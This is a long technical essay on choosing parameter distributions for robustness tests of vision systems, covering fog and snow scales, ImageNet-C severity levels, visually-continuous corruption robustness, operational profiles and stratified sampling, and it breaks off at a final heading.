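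A tester who takes the principle literally could also check the system interval by interval. The invented classifier would then fail the test because of severe snow, however rare severe snow was. This method removes the need to choose weights, but it needs more test images, and with many intervals some will fail by chance unless the tester corrects for the number of intervals. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) similarly maps the combinations of weather and light at which each detector meets a fixed requirement. A buyer could compare such a map with the local weather.

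### What a human limit can and cannot justify

Road signs, speed limits and headlamps all suit human eyesight. If drivers can recognise a car through light frost, an automated car that can't is worse than the human driver it replaces, and a manufacturer would struggle to defend it. UN regulations on automated driving similarly require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Another team can also check a measured human limit by repeating the experiment, which isn't possible with a limit that one researcher set by eye.

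The experiment differs greatly from driving, however. A driver sees a moving scene for more than 200 milliseconds and can slow down when it becomes unclear, as a careful driver does in fog. An earlier draft of the UN rules referred to a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Viewing time matters enough that Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, used it to calibrate the difficulty of images. With longer views, people would probably tolerate stronger changes, and the required range would grow. A 200-millisecond limit is therefore hard to justify for a safety requirement, though it may be the right choice for comparing human vision with neural networks.

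Human ability is also becoming less useful as an upper limit. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and 58 vision models on six new kinds of distortion, such as pictures rebuilt as mosaics or covered with stickers. The people had 2.5 seconds to view each image, and the best models matched or outperformed the best of them. These distortions are deliberately artificial, so the result doesn't show that any model sees better than a driver in fog. But a system may well work in some conditions where people fail, and a test that stops at the human limit can't measure that.

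Such a test also does not measure how a system behaves beyond the human limit. It gives no weight to fog too dense for human vision, though a car may still encounter it. The manufacturer needs a separate requirement for that case, for example that the car recognises the fog and stops safely.

Even a perfectly measured human limit would not determine how to weight parameter values, because it defines what a system should tolerate without measuring how often the system will encounter it. If the task and images were similar, the threshold for snow would be the same for fleets in northern Finland and Singapore, but their failure rates could be very different.

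## Why "uniform" depends on the scale it is applied to

Testers can describe most image transformations on more than one scale, and a distribution that is uniform on one scale is usually uneven on another. A tester with no weather data may choose a uniform distribution because it seems to favour no setting, but which settings it favours depends on the scale. With fog, the choice of scale alone can more than double the measured failure rate.

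### The same fog on three scales

Programs that add fog to photographs often take as their parameter the extinction coefficient, β, which measures how strongly each metre of air weakens the light passing through it. Drivers and weather services think in terms of visibility, V. Koschmieder's law, a formula from atmospheric optics, connects the two. The contrast of a dark object against the horizon falls with distance d in proportion to e^(−βd). If a person needs 5% of the original contrast to make the object out, then

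e^(−βV) = 0.05, so V = ln 20 / β ≈ 3/β

Visibility between 50 and 1,000 m therefore corresponds to β between 0.06 and 0.003 per metre. A visibility of 100 m corresponds to β = 0.03, which is about halfway along the β scale but close to the bottom of the V scale. The share of tests with visibility below 100 m is

- uniform in β: (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.06 − 0.003) = 53%
- uniform in log V: ln(100/50) / ln(1,000/50) = 23%
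- uniform in V: (100 − 50) / (1,000 − 50) = 5%

System 1, the invented system from the two-region example, fails on 15% of images between 50 and 200 m and on 3% between 200 and 1,000 m. The table compares it with System 3, also invented, which fails on 10% and 5%.

| Uniform in | Tests below 100 m | Tests above 500 m | Median visibility | System 1 fails on | System 3 fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
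| β | 53% | 5% | 95 m | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| log V | 23% | 23% | 224 m | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| V | 5% | 53% | 525 m | 4.9% | 5.8% |

All three testers could truthfully report that they sampled fog uniformly between 50 and 1,000 m. Two of them would recommend System 3, and the one who sampled V would recommend System 1.

If a second scale u is a function g of the parameter c, the probability density of u equals the density of c divided by |g′(c)|. A flat density therefore stays flat only if the slope g′ is constant, as it is when converting metres to feet but not when taking a reciprocal, a square or a logarithm. For example, a uniform β gives visibility V a density proportional to 1/V², so a one-metre interval near 50 m gets 400 times as many tests as one near 1,000 m.

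The scale also determines how much the limits of the range affect the mix of tests. If the tester raises the upper limit from 1,000 to 2,000 m, the share of tests below 100 m falls only from 53% to 51% under a uniform β, but halves from 5.3% to 2.6% under a uniform V.

### The principle of indifference

Philosophers know this as a problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to expect one possibility more than another should give them equal probabilities. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and warned in the same passage that it could lead to contradictions.

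The contradictions for continuous quantities are known as Bertrand's paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube has sides shorter than 1/2 foot is 1/2. These cubes have faces smaller than 1/4 square foot and volumes smaller than 1/8 cubic foot. A uniform distribution over area would therefore give them a probability of 1/4, and a uniform distribution over volume would give them 1/8.

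In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science Norton discusses pairs of reciprocal quantities, such as the wavelength and frequency of light. V and β are also reciprocals, apart from the factor of 3. The bands from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, but the first covers 150 terahertz of frequency and the second only 70. Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't help, because a continuous range has no finest division. Bertrand himself judged the question in his best-known paradox to be badly posed.

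The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to repair the principle of indifference by requiring that two versions of a problem receive the same probabilities if they rest on the same knowledge. For fog, this favours the logarithmic scale. Because log β = log 3 − log V, a distribution that is uniform in log V is also uniform in log β, so a tester who starts from V and one who starts from β arrive at the same distribution.

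That is a good reason to prefer the logarithm to an arbitrary choice between V and β, but it provides no information about weather. In the invented regions A and B, visibility between 50 and 200 m makes up 17% and 29% of the fog in the tested range, whereas the logarithmic distribution gives it 46%. A logarithmic scale also can't include perfectly clear air, where β is zero. Norton accepts that people should treat possibilities alike when they have no reason to distinguish them, but denies that they can always express this by assigning probabilities.

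A tester can still use a uniform distribution to spread tests over a range, but the resulting average is not free of assumptions.

### Five preset levels

Many testers use a short list of settings instead of sampling. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which many later benchmarks imitate. It applies 15 types of image transformation, which they call corruptions, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity, making 75 versions of every image.

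To score a classifier on one type, they add up its error rates at the five levels and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruption types being harder than others.

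This formula contains a parameter distribution. It gives equal weight to the five levels within each type and to the fifteen types, so the three types of noise together have 20% of the weight and fog has about 7%. Unaltered images have no weight. Dividing by AlexNet's error also makes a percentage point of error count for more on types where AlexNet did well. If AlexNet failed on 90% of noisy images and 60% of brightened ones, a point of error on brightened images would count one and a half times as much as a point on noisy ones.

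Hendrycks and Dietterich defined the quantity they wanted to measure as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by probabilities that approximate "the real-world frequency of these corruptions". They then chose corruption types that occur often in natural images, but weighted all the types and all five severity levels equally.

They included several levels because corruptions occur at different intensities, and they describe the result as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". That describes the ends of the range without explaining where the levels in between should fall. The settings themselves are visible in the code. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy with these values for images larger than 64 pixels:

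| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness added (full scale = 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Fog, amount | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog, texture | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Brightness rises in equal steps from one level to the next, so weighting the levels equally approximates a uniform distribution. Gaussian noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 per level, so equal weights approximate a distribution that is uniform in the logarithm of the noise. Three of the five noise levels lie in the lowest third of the range.

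Fog levels are harder to interpret. Between levels 3 and 4, the amount of fog stays the same and only its texture changes. The code also doesn't account for each object's distance, so no level corresponds to a visibility in metres, and a tester can't look up how often level 4 occurs on a given road.

The meaning of a level also changes with image size. For images up to 32 pixels wide, level 5 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is lower than that of level 2 noise for large images.

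### How recent benchmarks set severity

Some newer benchmarks, including *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), set their levels with an image-quality score instead of choosing parameter values directly. That paper takes four transformations from the older benchmarks and adds six that imitate sensor and transmission faults. It calibrates the six new ones on 500 images per dataset, using PSNR, which compares pixel values, and SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. Level 1 must have a PSNR near 25, and level 5 must have a PSNR of about 12 to 14 and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40.

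They did this before testing any model, so the models' results could not influence the levels. Even so, level 5 of the new transformations was often harsher than level 5 of the old ones. The researchers conclude that levels can be compared within one type of transformation, but that the same level doesn't mean equal difficulty across types.

*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for systems that estimate motion and depth, uses a target SSIM of 0.7 for colour, blur, image quality and weather transformations but 0.2 for noise, because it found that these values looked about equally strong. As a check, people were shown a clean frame with three altered versions and asked which alteration was the most reasonable, and their average agreement was 87%. The gap between 0.7 and 0.2 is evidence that equal steps on a quality score need not look equal to people.

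Steps that look equal to people may also differ in difficulty for a network. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that the levels in image-quality assessment datasets are spaced by perceived change, whereas corruption benchmarks tend to use fixed parameter steps. It warns that the same nominal level can affect different models differently.

Testers also change the range of existing benchmarks. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object. The reason is sensible, but averaging the remaining levels gives each a weight of one quarter instead of one fifth, and the result is not comparable with a published five-level score.

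### Uniform parameters and uneven visual change

Hu and colleagues, who sampled parameters uniformly, also measured the visual change, Δv, in the benchmark images. For many transformations, the images bunched at certain degrees of change or left gaps between them. A plain average over such images gives most weight to the degrees where the images bunch.

The classifiers ranked in a different order under the paper's own method. One fell from first to fifth under JPEG compression. Another fell from second place to last of seven, but only when predictions were scored for consistency instead of accuracy, so that drop isn't evidence about the weights. Under defocus blur, ResNet50 rose from last of six to fourth, but its loss of accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the losses of the classifiers it overtook, which is too little to rule out chance. The JPEG result is firmer because first and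 fifth place were 2.7 points apart, although more than the weights had changed.

Sampling a parameter uniformly doesn't produce uniform visual change either. When Shen and colleagues sampled brightness uniformly, most of their images had a Δv between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for most of the brightened images in ImageNet-C. Their images were still clustered, but at higher values of Δv.

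### Averaging over visual change

Shen and colleagues therefore made the average uniform in Δv itself. They call the result visually-continuous corruption robustness, or VCR. Let a(v) be the share of correct answers among altered images whose visual change is v. Then

VCR = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

which is the average height of the accuracy curve from no visual change to the loss of all visual information. A second version uses consistency of predictions instead of accuracy. Unlike the human-tolerated range, the integral extends to images that nobody could recognise.

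To estimate VCR, they draw an image and a parameter value at random, alter the image, and compute its Δv. After many repetitions, they sort the results into 40 equal intervals of Δv and calculate the accuracy in each. They then fit a smoothing spline (a flexible curve), constrained to start at the system's accuracy on unaltered images and only fall as visual change increases. The area under this curve is the estimate.

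Drawing the parameter values uniformly puts far more images in some intervals than in others. This doesn't bias the area estimate in the way it would bias a plain average. Suppose one interval has 4,000 images and another has 40, and the true accuracy is 80% in both. The standard error is 0.6 percentage points in the first and 6.3 in the second, but both measurements centre on 80%. The area weights each interval by its width, whereas a plain average would give the first interval a hundred times the weight of the second.

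The argument requires enough images in every interval. Shen and colleagues counted an interval as covered if it had at least 20 images, and compared their test sets with ImageNet-C:

| Transformation | Intervals covered, ImageNet-C | Intervals covered, VCR test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
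| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C covers less despite having five times as many images per transformation. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with a Δv below 0.5. The classifiers NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images, but NoisyMix_new had the higher VCR.

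Some of the missing coverage may not matter. The defocus blur images in ImageNet-C stop at a Δv of about 0.8, and a tester might reasonably leave out stronger blur. Gaps at the mild end are harder to defend, because mild changes are probably common in practice.

Shot noise and impulse noise have low coverage even in the VCR test sets, because both grow exponentially with their parameter and uniform sampling produces few mild examples. Accuracy in the resulting gap is estimated with the spline. If accuracy never rises as Δv increases, the possible error is limited. For example, if accuracy is 95% on clean images and 90% at the first covered interval (Δv = 0.4), the true curve must lie between those values in the gap, so the gap can shift the VCR by at most 0.4 × 5 = 2 points.

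### What a uniform visual change leaves out

The parameter distribution still affects VCR because, as with the large and small snowflakes, it determines the mix of images at each Δv. Suppose that at a Δv of 0.6 half the images in a test are low-contrast scenes with β = 0.01 and the other half are high-contrast scenes with β = 0.04. A system is right on 90% of the first and 70% of the second. If the tester drew β uniformly, the accuracy at that Δv is 80%. If the tester had drawn V uniformly instead, the lighter fog would be 16 times as common as the denser fog, and the accuracy would be

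(16 × 90% + 1 × 70%) / 17 = 88.8%

More data would not make the two figures agree. Shen and colleagues discard the parameter values after sorting the images by Δv, so the curve doesn't show which settings caused the failures.

Δv is also only one possible scale. A distribution that is uniform in Δv is not uniform in Δv², and the definition of VIF, the quality score behind Δv, gives no reason to prefer either. A system that is 95% accurate up to a Δv of 0.8 and 50% accurate beyond it averages 86% if Δv is uniform and 79% if Δv² is uniform. An image-quality score gives testers a useful common scale for blur, frost and noise, but they are still choosing to weight that scale evenly.

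A tester who followed Shen and colleagues' suggestion to favour heavy snow in the Arctic would have to work out how often Arctic snow produces each degree of visual change.

### Gaps between people and networks

Shen and colleagues also used the uniform average to compare networks with people. They tested 14 transformations on 21 networks and 7,718 participants, who sorted briefly shown pictures into 16 categories. They collected about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals.

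For each network they computed a human-relative index, which is 1 minus the fraction of the area under the human curve that lies above the network's curve. A network scores 1 if it matches or beats people at every Δv, and doing better than people at one Δv does not make up for doing worse at another.

Under Gaussian noise, three networks scored 1 for consistency of predictions, but none did for accuracy. Those three also beat human accuracy when Δv was above 0.85. The largest remaining gaps were for blur. Under median blur, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 0.53 accuracy, compared with about 0.84 for people, and its human-relative index was 0.64.

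Retraining on about 12,000 images, with alterations sampled the same way as in the test, raised ResNet-50's average to 0.69 and its index to 0.83. This suggests that much of the original gap came from unfamiliarity with those alterations. The higher scores may also exaggerate the network's robustness to other changes, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on their benchmark's corruptions. The networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the gaps don't describe current systems.

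The human data also support the earlier point that images with the same visual change can differ in difficulty for a network. People's accuracy fell similarly under Gaussian and uniform noise, but at a Δv above 0.8 the networks performed better under uniform noise.

### The case for a standard test

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed test to prevent researchers from changing the criteria or picking the corruptions that favoured their own method. The benchmark's instructions, copied in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the ready-made image files rather than altering images afresh, so that "evaluation is deterministic and consistent". Two laboratories can then compare their results without sharing code. Uniform sampling can offer the same benefit if the tester publishes the sampled images.

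Such a test also isn't tied to any particular use. The developer of a general-purpose classifier doesn't know whether customers will run it in Helsinki or Dubai, and weights based on one city's weather would suit few of them. Equal weights are a reasonable convention for testing whether a new training method makes networks more robust to many kinds of image corruption.

Averages with equal weights are less suitable for choosing a system to deploy. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe ImageNet-C in their abstract as "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". An equal-weight average supports that conclusion only if the classifiers' response curves don't cross, or if the application calls for similar weights.

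### Publishing the response curve

A tester can keep the standard score and also publish the response curve, much as Dünkel and colleagues recommend. Unlike an average, the failure rate at each point on the curve doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If a system fails on 15% of images at β = 0.03, it also fails on 15% at a visibility of 100 m, because both values describe the same fog. Readers who prefer another scale can relabel the axis.

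An average can hide large differences in performance between levels. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how well a network called SegFormer labelled the regions of a road scene, scoring the overlap between its regions and the true ones. The score was 0.66 on unaltered images. Averaged over five levels, it was similar under JPEG compression (0.59) and fog (0.56). But it never fell below 0.56 under JPEG compression, while under fog it ranged from 0.67 at the best level to 0.29 at the worst. A buyer in a foggy region needs to know that range as well as the average.

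The curve's horizontal axis should have a physical unit where possible, so that the curve is useful outside the laboratory. Testers can match a visibility in metres, but not "level 4", to weather records, provided that the artificial fog resembles real fog. Each point also needs a sample size. To measure a failure rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 3,500 independent images at that setting.

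The number of combinations to test grows quickly when a transformation has several parameters. The snow effect in the YAMLE code has seven, so trying five values of each gives 78,125 combinations. A tester can only publish results for some of them, and selecting which ones is again a choice of distribution. Publishing one record per trial, with the image, all the parameter values, the Δv and the outcome, would at least let readers reweight the combinations that the test covered.

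## Testing in proportion to how often conditions occur

The weights can match how often each condition occurs in the system's actual use. If a car drives through dense fog for one hour in every 2,000, then one test image in 2,000 should show dense fog. The average R(P) then estimates the failure rate in service. For this, the tester has to know how often each condition occurs, and very few tests cover rare conditions, which may be the most dangerous.

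### Statistical testing of ordinary software

John Musa, co-author of the 1989 paper on the operational profile, explained the idea at length in a 1993 article that neural network researchers now cite. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood use the term "statistical testing" for random testing in proportion to use. They argue that no other kind of testing directly supports an estimate of reliability. Statistical testing also tends to find the defects that cause the most frequent failures first, so programmers fix them sooner. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, points out that a problem arises when usage changes, for example because users behave differently.

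### Building a failure rate from small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied the operational profile to neural networks. They estimate λ, the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. This is the same kind of average as R(P), taken over whole inputs instead of one transformation parameter. Since nobody can test every input, they divide the input space into m small cells and add up the cells' failure rates λᵢ, weighted by their probabilities in use Opᵢ:

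λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

All the inputs in a cell should have the same true label, so that every test there can use it. Zhao and colleagues therefore find the smallest distance between two recorded inputs with different labels and make the cells narrower than that. They estimate each cell's probability with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump over every recorded input and adds them up.

The researchers give a cell the label of the data it contains. If a cell is empty, they label it by a majority vote of the network's predictions, which assumes that the network does better there than random guessing. If a cell contains conflicting labels, they count the whole cell as a failure. In the remaining cells, they draw inputs uniformly and count the errors.

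Both factors are estimates, so each has a mean E and a variance V. If all the estimates are independent, then

E[λ] = Σ E[Opᵢ] E[λᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] V[λᵢ])

and λ lies below E[λ] + 1.96 √V[λ] with 97.5% confidence.

They tried the method on three sets of points in a square, one of them from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, and on two standard image collections:

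| Dataset | Error on ordinary test set | Failure rate, equal weight per cell | Failure rate, weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For MNIST, weighting by the profile cuts the estimated failure rate to about a third of the equal-weight figure. For CIFAR-10, it makes almost no difference because the profile is nearly flat. In the Siemens challenge, it raises the rate because the classifier makes most of its errors near the boundary between the two classes, where the data are densest.

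These profiles come from the datasets. Zhao and colleagues assume that each dataset is a random sample of future use, but acknowledge that developers often balance training data on purpose. The MNIST figure therefore applies to MNIST's distribution of digits, which may differ from the distribution a bank or post office receives.

The stated confidence is also too high. For the Siemens challenge, the upper bound of 0.4899% is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. But each hump in the density estimate has a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells get their probabilities from nearly the same data and their errors are correlated. The formula treats those errors as independent, which the researchers call hard to justify. The published bounds also fit the formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be 0.88%.

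### Too many cells in an image

Dividing each side of a square into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range in two would give about 10²³⁶ cells.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They use 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, estimate the profile from the compressed images, and test only the most probable cells. This still left 170,000 cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, which would take roughly 20 and 43 hours to test at the speeds they report.

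They suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the probability and assuming the system fails in the rest. The untested 1% could then add a percentage point to the estimated failure rate, which may be more than the actual failure rate of a good system.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. They pick collected images at random instead of taking the most probable cells, then measure the failure rate close to each image and average these rates, weighted by the estimated profile.

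If the images already follow the profile, as the method assumes, and each has the same chance of selection, this procedure counts the profile twice. Suppose two regions of equal size account for 90% and 10% of use, and the system fails on 1% of inputs in the first and 20% in the second. The true failure rate is 2.9%, but the weighted average weights the regions 81 to 1 and gives 1.2%. A plain average over the randomly chosen images would have been correct.

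### Failures that users are likely to meet

The profile can also guide a search for failures. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a network gets wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, call one "operational" if it has a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This condition is stricter than looking natural, because a street under volcanic ash may look natural even though few drivers will ever see one.

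They cite a 1984 study of conventional software by E. N. Adams, in which about a third of the bugs would each take 5,000 years of ordinary running to show up. They conclude that testers shouldn't spend a limited budget on such bugs. This is less convincing for a large fleet, because a bug that rare would appear about every six weeks among a million cars that each drive for an hour a day.

Zhao and colleagues also concede that drawing tests only from the profile is an inefficient way to find bugs. They propose starting from images that are common in use and likely to cause trouble, then searching around each for realistic changes that increase the network's error. The developer would retrain the network on the failures and measure its reliability again. This measurement has to be separate because the search favours failures, so the share it finds is not a direct estimate of the failure rate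 in service. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. It leaves out deliberate attacks because a distribution over inputs can hardly predict what an attacker will do.

### A probability model of the operating conditions

Weather records can't supply frequencies for the eight numbers in a compressed image, because none of them is a visibility in metres or the height of the sun. In the September 2026 report that contains the dogs-and-cats example, Wiesbrock instead builds the profile from named conditions, using a model called a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON).

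An ontology here is a structured list of what can occur within the ODD and in what forms. For weather, it includes rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. It also includes season, time of day and temperature, which link these conditions. Choosing one form of each, such as snow, clear air, weak wind and a low sun, defines a class of situations. The modeller should keep dividing the classes until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class.

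The modeller then enters each form's marginal frequency, which is how often it occurs regardless of the other conditions. Weather services publish many of these frequencies. Seven conditions with four forms each have 16,384 combinations, but the modeller needs only 28 numbers.

Some combinations of conditions are impossible, such as snow in warm weather. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is cold 20% of the time. If the model treated snow and temperature as independent, 80% of the snow scenes would be in warm weather. Under the rule "no snow when warm", all the snow falls in the cold periods, so it snows during a quarter of them. With only these two conditions, the marginal frequencies and the rule determine how often each combination occurs.

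Other dependencies are looser. Temperature tends to peak around midday, and the modeller can describe this with a curve F(t) that gives a typical temperature for each time of day t. The software considers every joint distribution p(T, t) that keeps the recorded frequencies of temperature T and time t, and picks the one that minimises

Σ |T − F(t)| p(T, t)

This is an optimal transport problem, which asks how to move probability from one distribution to another most efficiently. The result follows the curve as closely as the recorded frequencies allow. Real weather is less regular, so the modeller can add noise, which spreads probability to neighbouring classes while preserving the marginal frequencies. With enough noise, the two conditions become independent.

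From this, the software computes a Bayesian network (a set of linked conditional probabilities) and draws classes of situations from it. It then draws exact values, usually uniformly within each class's interval. The result therefore still depends on which scale is used, such as visibility or extinction coefficient, unless the failure rate is constant within the class.

Wiesbrock demonstrates the model on a simplified railway with signals, stations, road crossings and weather. Wiesbrock does not compare a failure rate predicted this way with one measured in service, and names a thorough trial on an actual AI system as the next step.

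### Conditions that occur together

Fog is more common in the morning and evening, when the sun is low, and snow falls mainly in winter, when the sun is lower all day. A tester who samples fog, sun height and season independently will get the wrong frequencies for combinations such as fog with a low sun, even though the frequency of each condition is right.

In this invented example, fog occurs 4% of the time and low sun 20% of the time in every row:

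| | Neither | Low sun only | Fog only | Both | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System fails on | 1% | 3% | 5% | 40% | |
| Frequency if independent | 76.8% | 19.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.82% |
| Frequency if three quarters of fog comes with low sun | 79% | 17% | 1% | 3% | 2.55% |
| Frequency if all fog comes with low sun | 80% | 16% | 0% | 4% | 2.88% |

Drawing the two conditions independently would underestimate the failure rate in the second case by more than a quarter. If the two conditions occur together more often by an amount δ, the overall rate changes by

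δ × (r_both + r_neither − r_fog − r_sun)

where each r is a failure rate from the first row. Between the first two cases, this is 2.2% × 33%, or 0.73 percentage points. If fog and low sun simply added their separate effects, the bracket would be zero and marginal frequencies would be enough. Testers therefore need joint frequencies most for conditions that make each other worse.

If the modeller assumes that fog comes with low sun, optimal transport without noise would give the last row, and adding noise would move the result toward the first row. The result could therefore fall anywhere between 1.82% and 2.88% depending on the noise setting, so the modeller should check that setting against hourly weather records of both conditions.

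### The number of tests

To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d, Wiesbrock gives the rule

n ≥ (z/d)² p

where n is the number of random tests and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). It works for low failure rates, where the variance of the number of failures roughly equals its mean. For a failure rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point,

n ≥ (1.96 / 0.005)² × 0.01 ≈ 1,540

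The tester needs a rough estimate of p beforehand, for example from a small pilot test. The tests also have to be independent, so 1,540 video frames from one foggy drive provide far less information than 1,540 independent tests.

With a margin of half the failure rate, as here, the rule becomes n ≈ 15/p. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million would then take about 15 million tests, and checking the railway requirement of one missed person in 100 million would take about 1.5 billion.

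Wiesbrock gives another formula for deciding whether a system meets a limit p₀ when its true failure rate p is probably about half of that:

n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

z₁ sets the risk of rejecting a good system, and z₂ sets the risk of accepting a system whose failure rate is at the limit. For a limit of 1%, a 20% risk of wrong rejection and a 5% risk of wrong acceptance, the tester needs about 2,000 tests. Confirming a specific failure rate can take more tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, with error risks of 20%, takes 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures.

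### Rare conditions almost disappear

In region A from the earlier example, visibility is below 50 m only 0.05% of the time. The probability that 1,000 random tests include no such fog at all is

(1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

Even if the tester specified visibilities down to 50 m or less, most such test runs include no examples of the densest fog. The tester would need about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one, and 200,000 to expect a hundred.

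System 1 fails on 60% of images in the densest fog, but such fog is so rare that these failures add only 0.03 percentage points to its overall failure rate of 1.09%. A tester who also wants to know how the system behaves in that fog should sample it more often than it occurs, then calculate the overall failure rate by weighting each visibility band's rate by the band's real frequency.

Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend such stratified sampling and allocate the tests by a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In its standard form, the number of tests in each band is proportional to

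Pᵢ √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

where Pᵢ is the band's frequency and rᵢ its failure rate. (The formula printed in their paper lacks the square root.) For System 1 in region A, three ways of dividing 1,000 tests compare as follows, with uncertainties given as one standard error:

| Division of the tests | Tests below 50 m | Uncertainty of overall rate | Uncertainty of rate below 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in proportion to frequency | 0.5 on average | 0.33 points | usually no data |
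| Neyman's rule | 2 | 0.32 points | 35 points |
| Equal numbers in all four bands | 250 | 0.62 points | 3.1 points |

Neyman's rule barely helps with the densest fog because it is designed to estimate the overall rate. Running equal numbers of tests in each condition gives a useful figure for that fog but nearly doubles the uncertainty of the overall rate. A tester who needs both figures should probably run two separate tests. Strigini and Littlewood likewise treat testing for rare conditions as a separate activity to combine with statistical testing.

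### Frequency is not harm

R(P) counts every failure equally, whether the system misses a parked car at walking pace or a pedestrian in fog at motorway speed. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences, and Wiesbrock uses this definition too. If s(c) is the average harm from a failure in condition c, the expected harm is

H = Σ P(c) r(c) s(c)

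In region A, System 2 has the lower failure rate overall, but System 1 does better in fog. If failures at visibilities below 200 m are more than 16 times as harmful as other failures, System 1 is the better choice. A ratio that high is plausible if drivers keep their speed up in fog, but less plausible if the car slows down.

Software engineers have long considered both how often conditions occur and how severe failures would be. Williams's (2014) tutorial on Musa's methods, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaches them to distribute test cases using both the operational profile and the criticality of each function. For a vision system, determining severity requires analyzing the whole vehicle. Dong and colleagues traced how a wrong label from the underwater vehicle's object detector could pass to its path planning and lead to a collision.

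Severities are harder to measure than frequencies, and people can reasonably disagree about them. The tester should therefore report the failure rates and frequencies separately from H, so that a regulator can recompute H with different severities.

### Separate requirements for each condition

Some requirements should hold in every condition, however rare. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggested in 2024 that if skin colour should not affect a system, the test should use equal numbers of people of each skin colour. Testing equal numbers did not reveal the problem in the railway example, so Wiesbrock's 2026 report requires each group to meet the limit separately.

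The same method works for weather. To test a requirement for fog, the tester fixes the visibility and samples the other conditions as often as they occur in fog, P(other conditions | fog). This gives more low sun and more winter scenes than the yearly average would. The test no longer depends on how often fog itself occurs.

Separate requirements for each condition increase the number of tests. For twenty conditions, each with a failure rate of about 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, the tester needs about 31,000 tests instead of 1,540. The tester also has to decide how finely to divide the conditions.

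### The case for covering combinations

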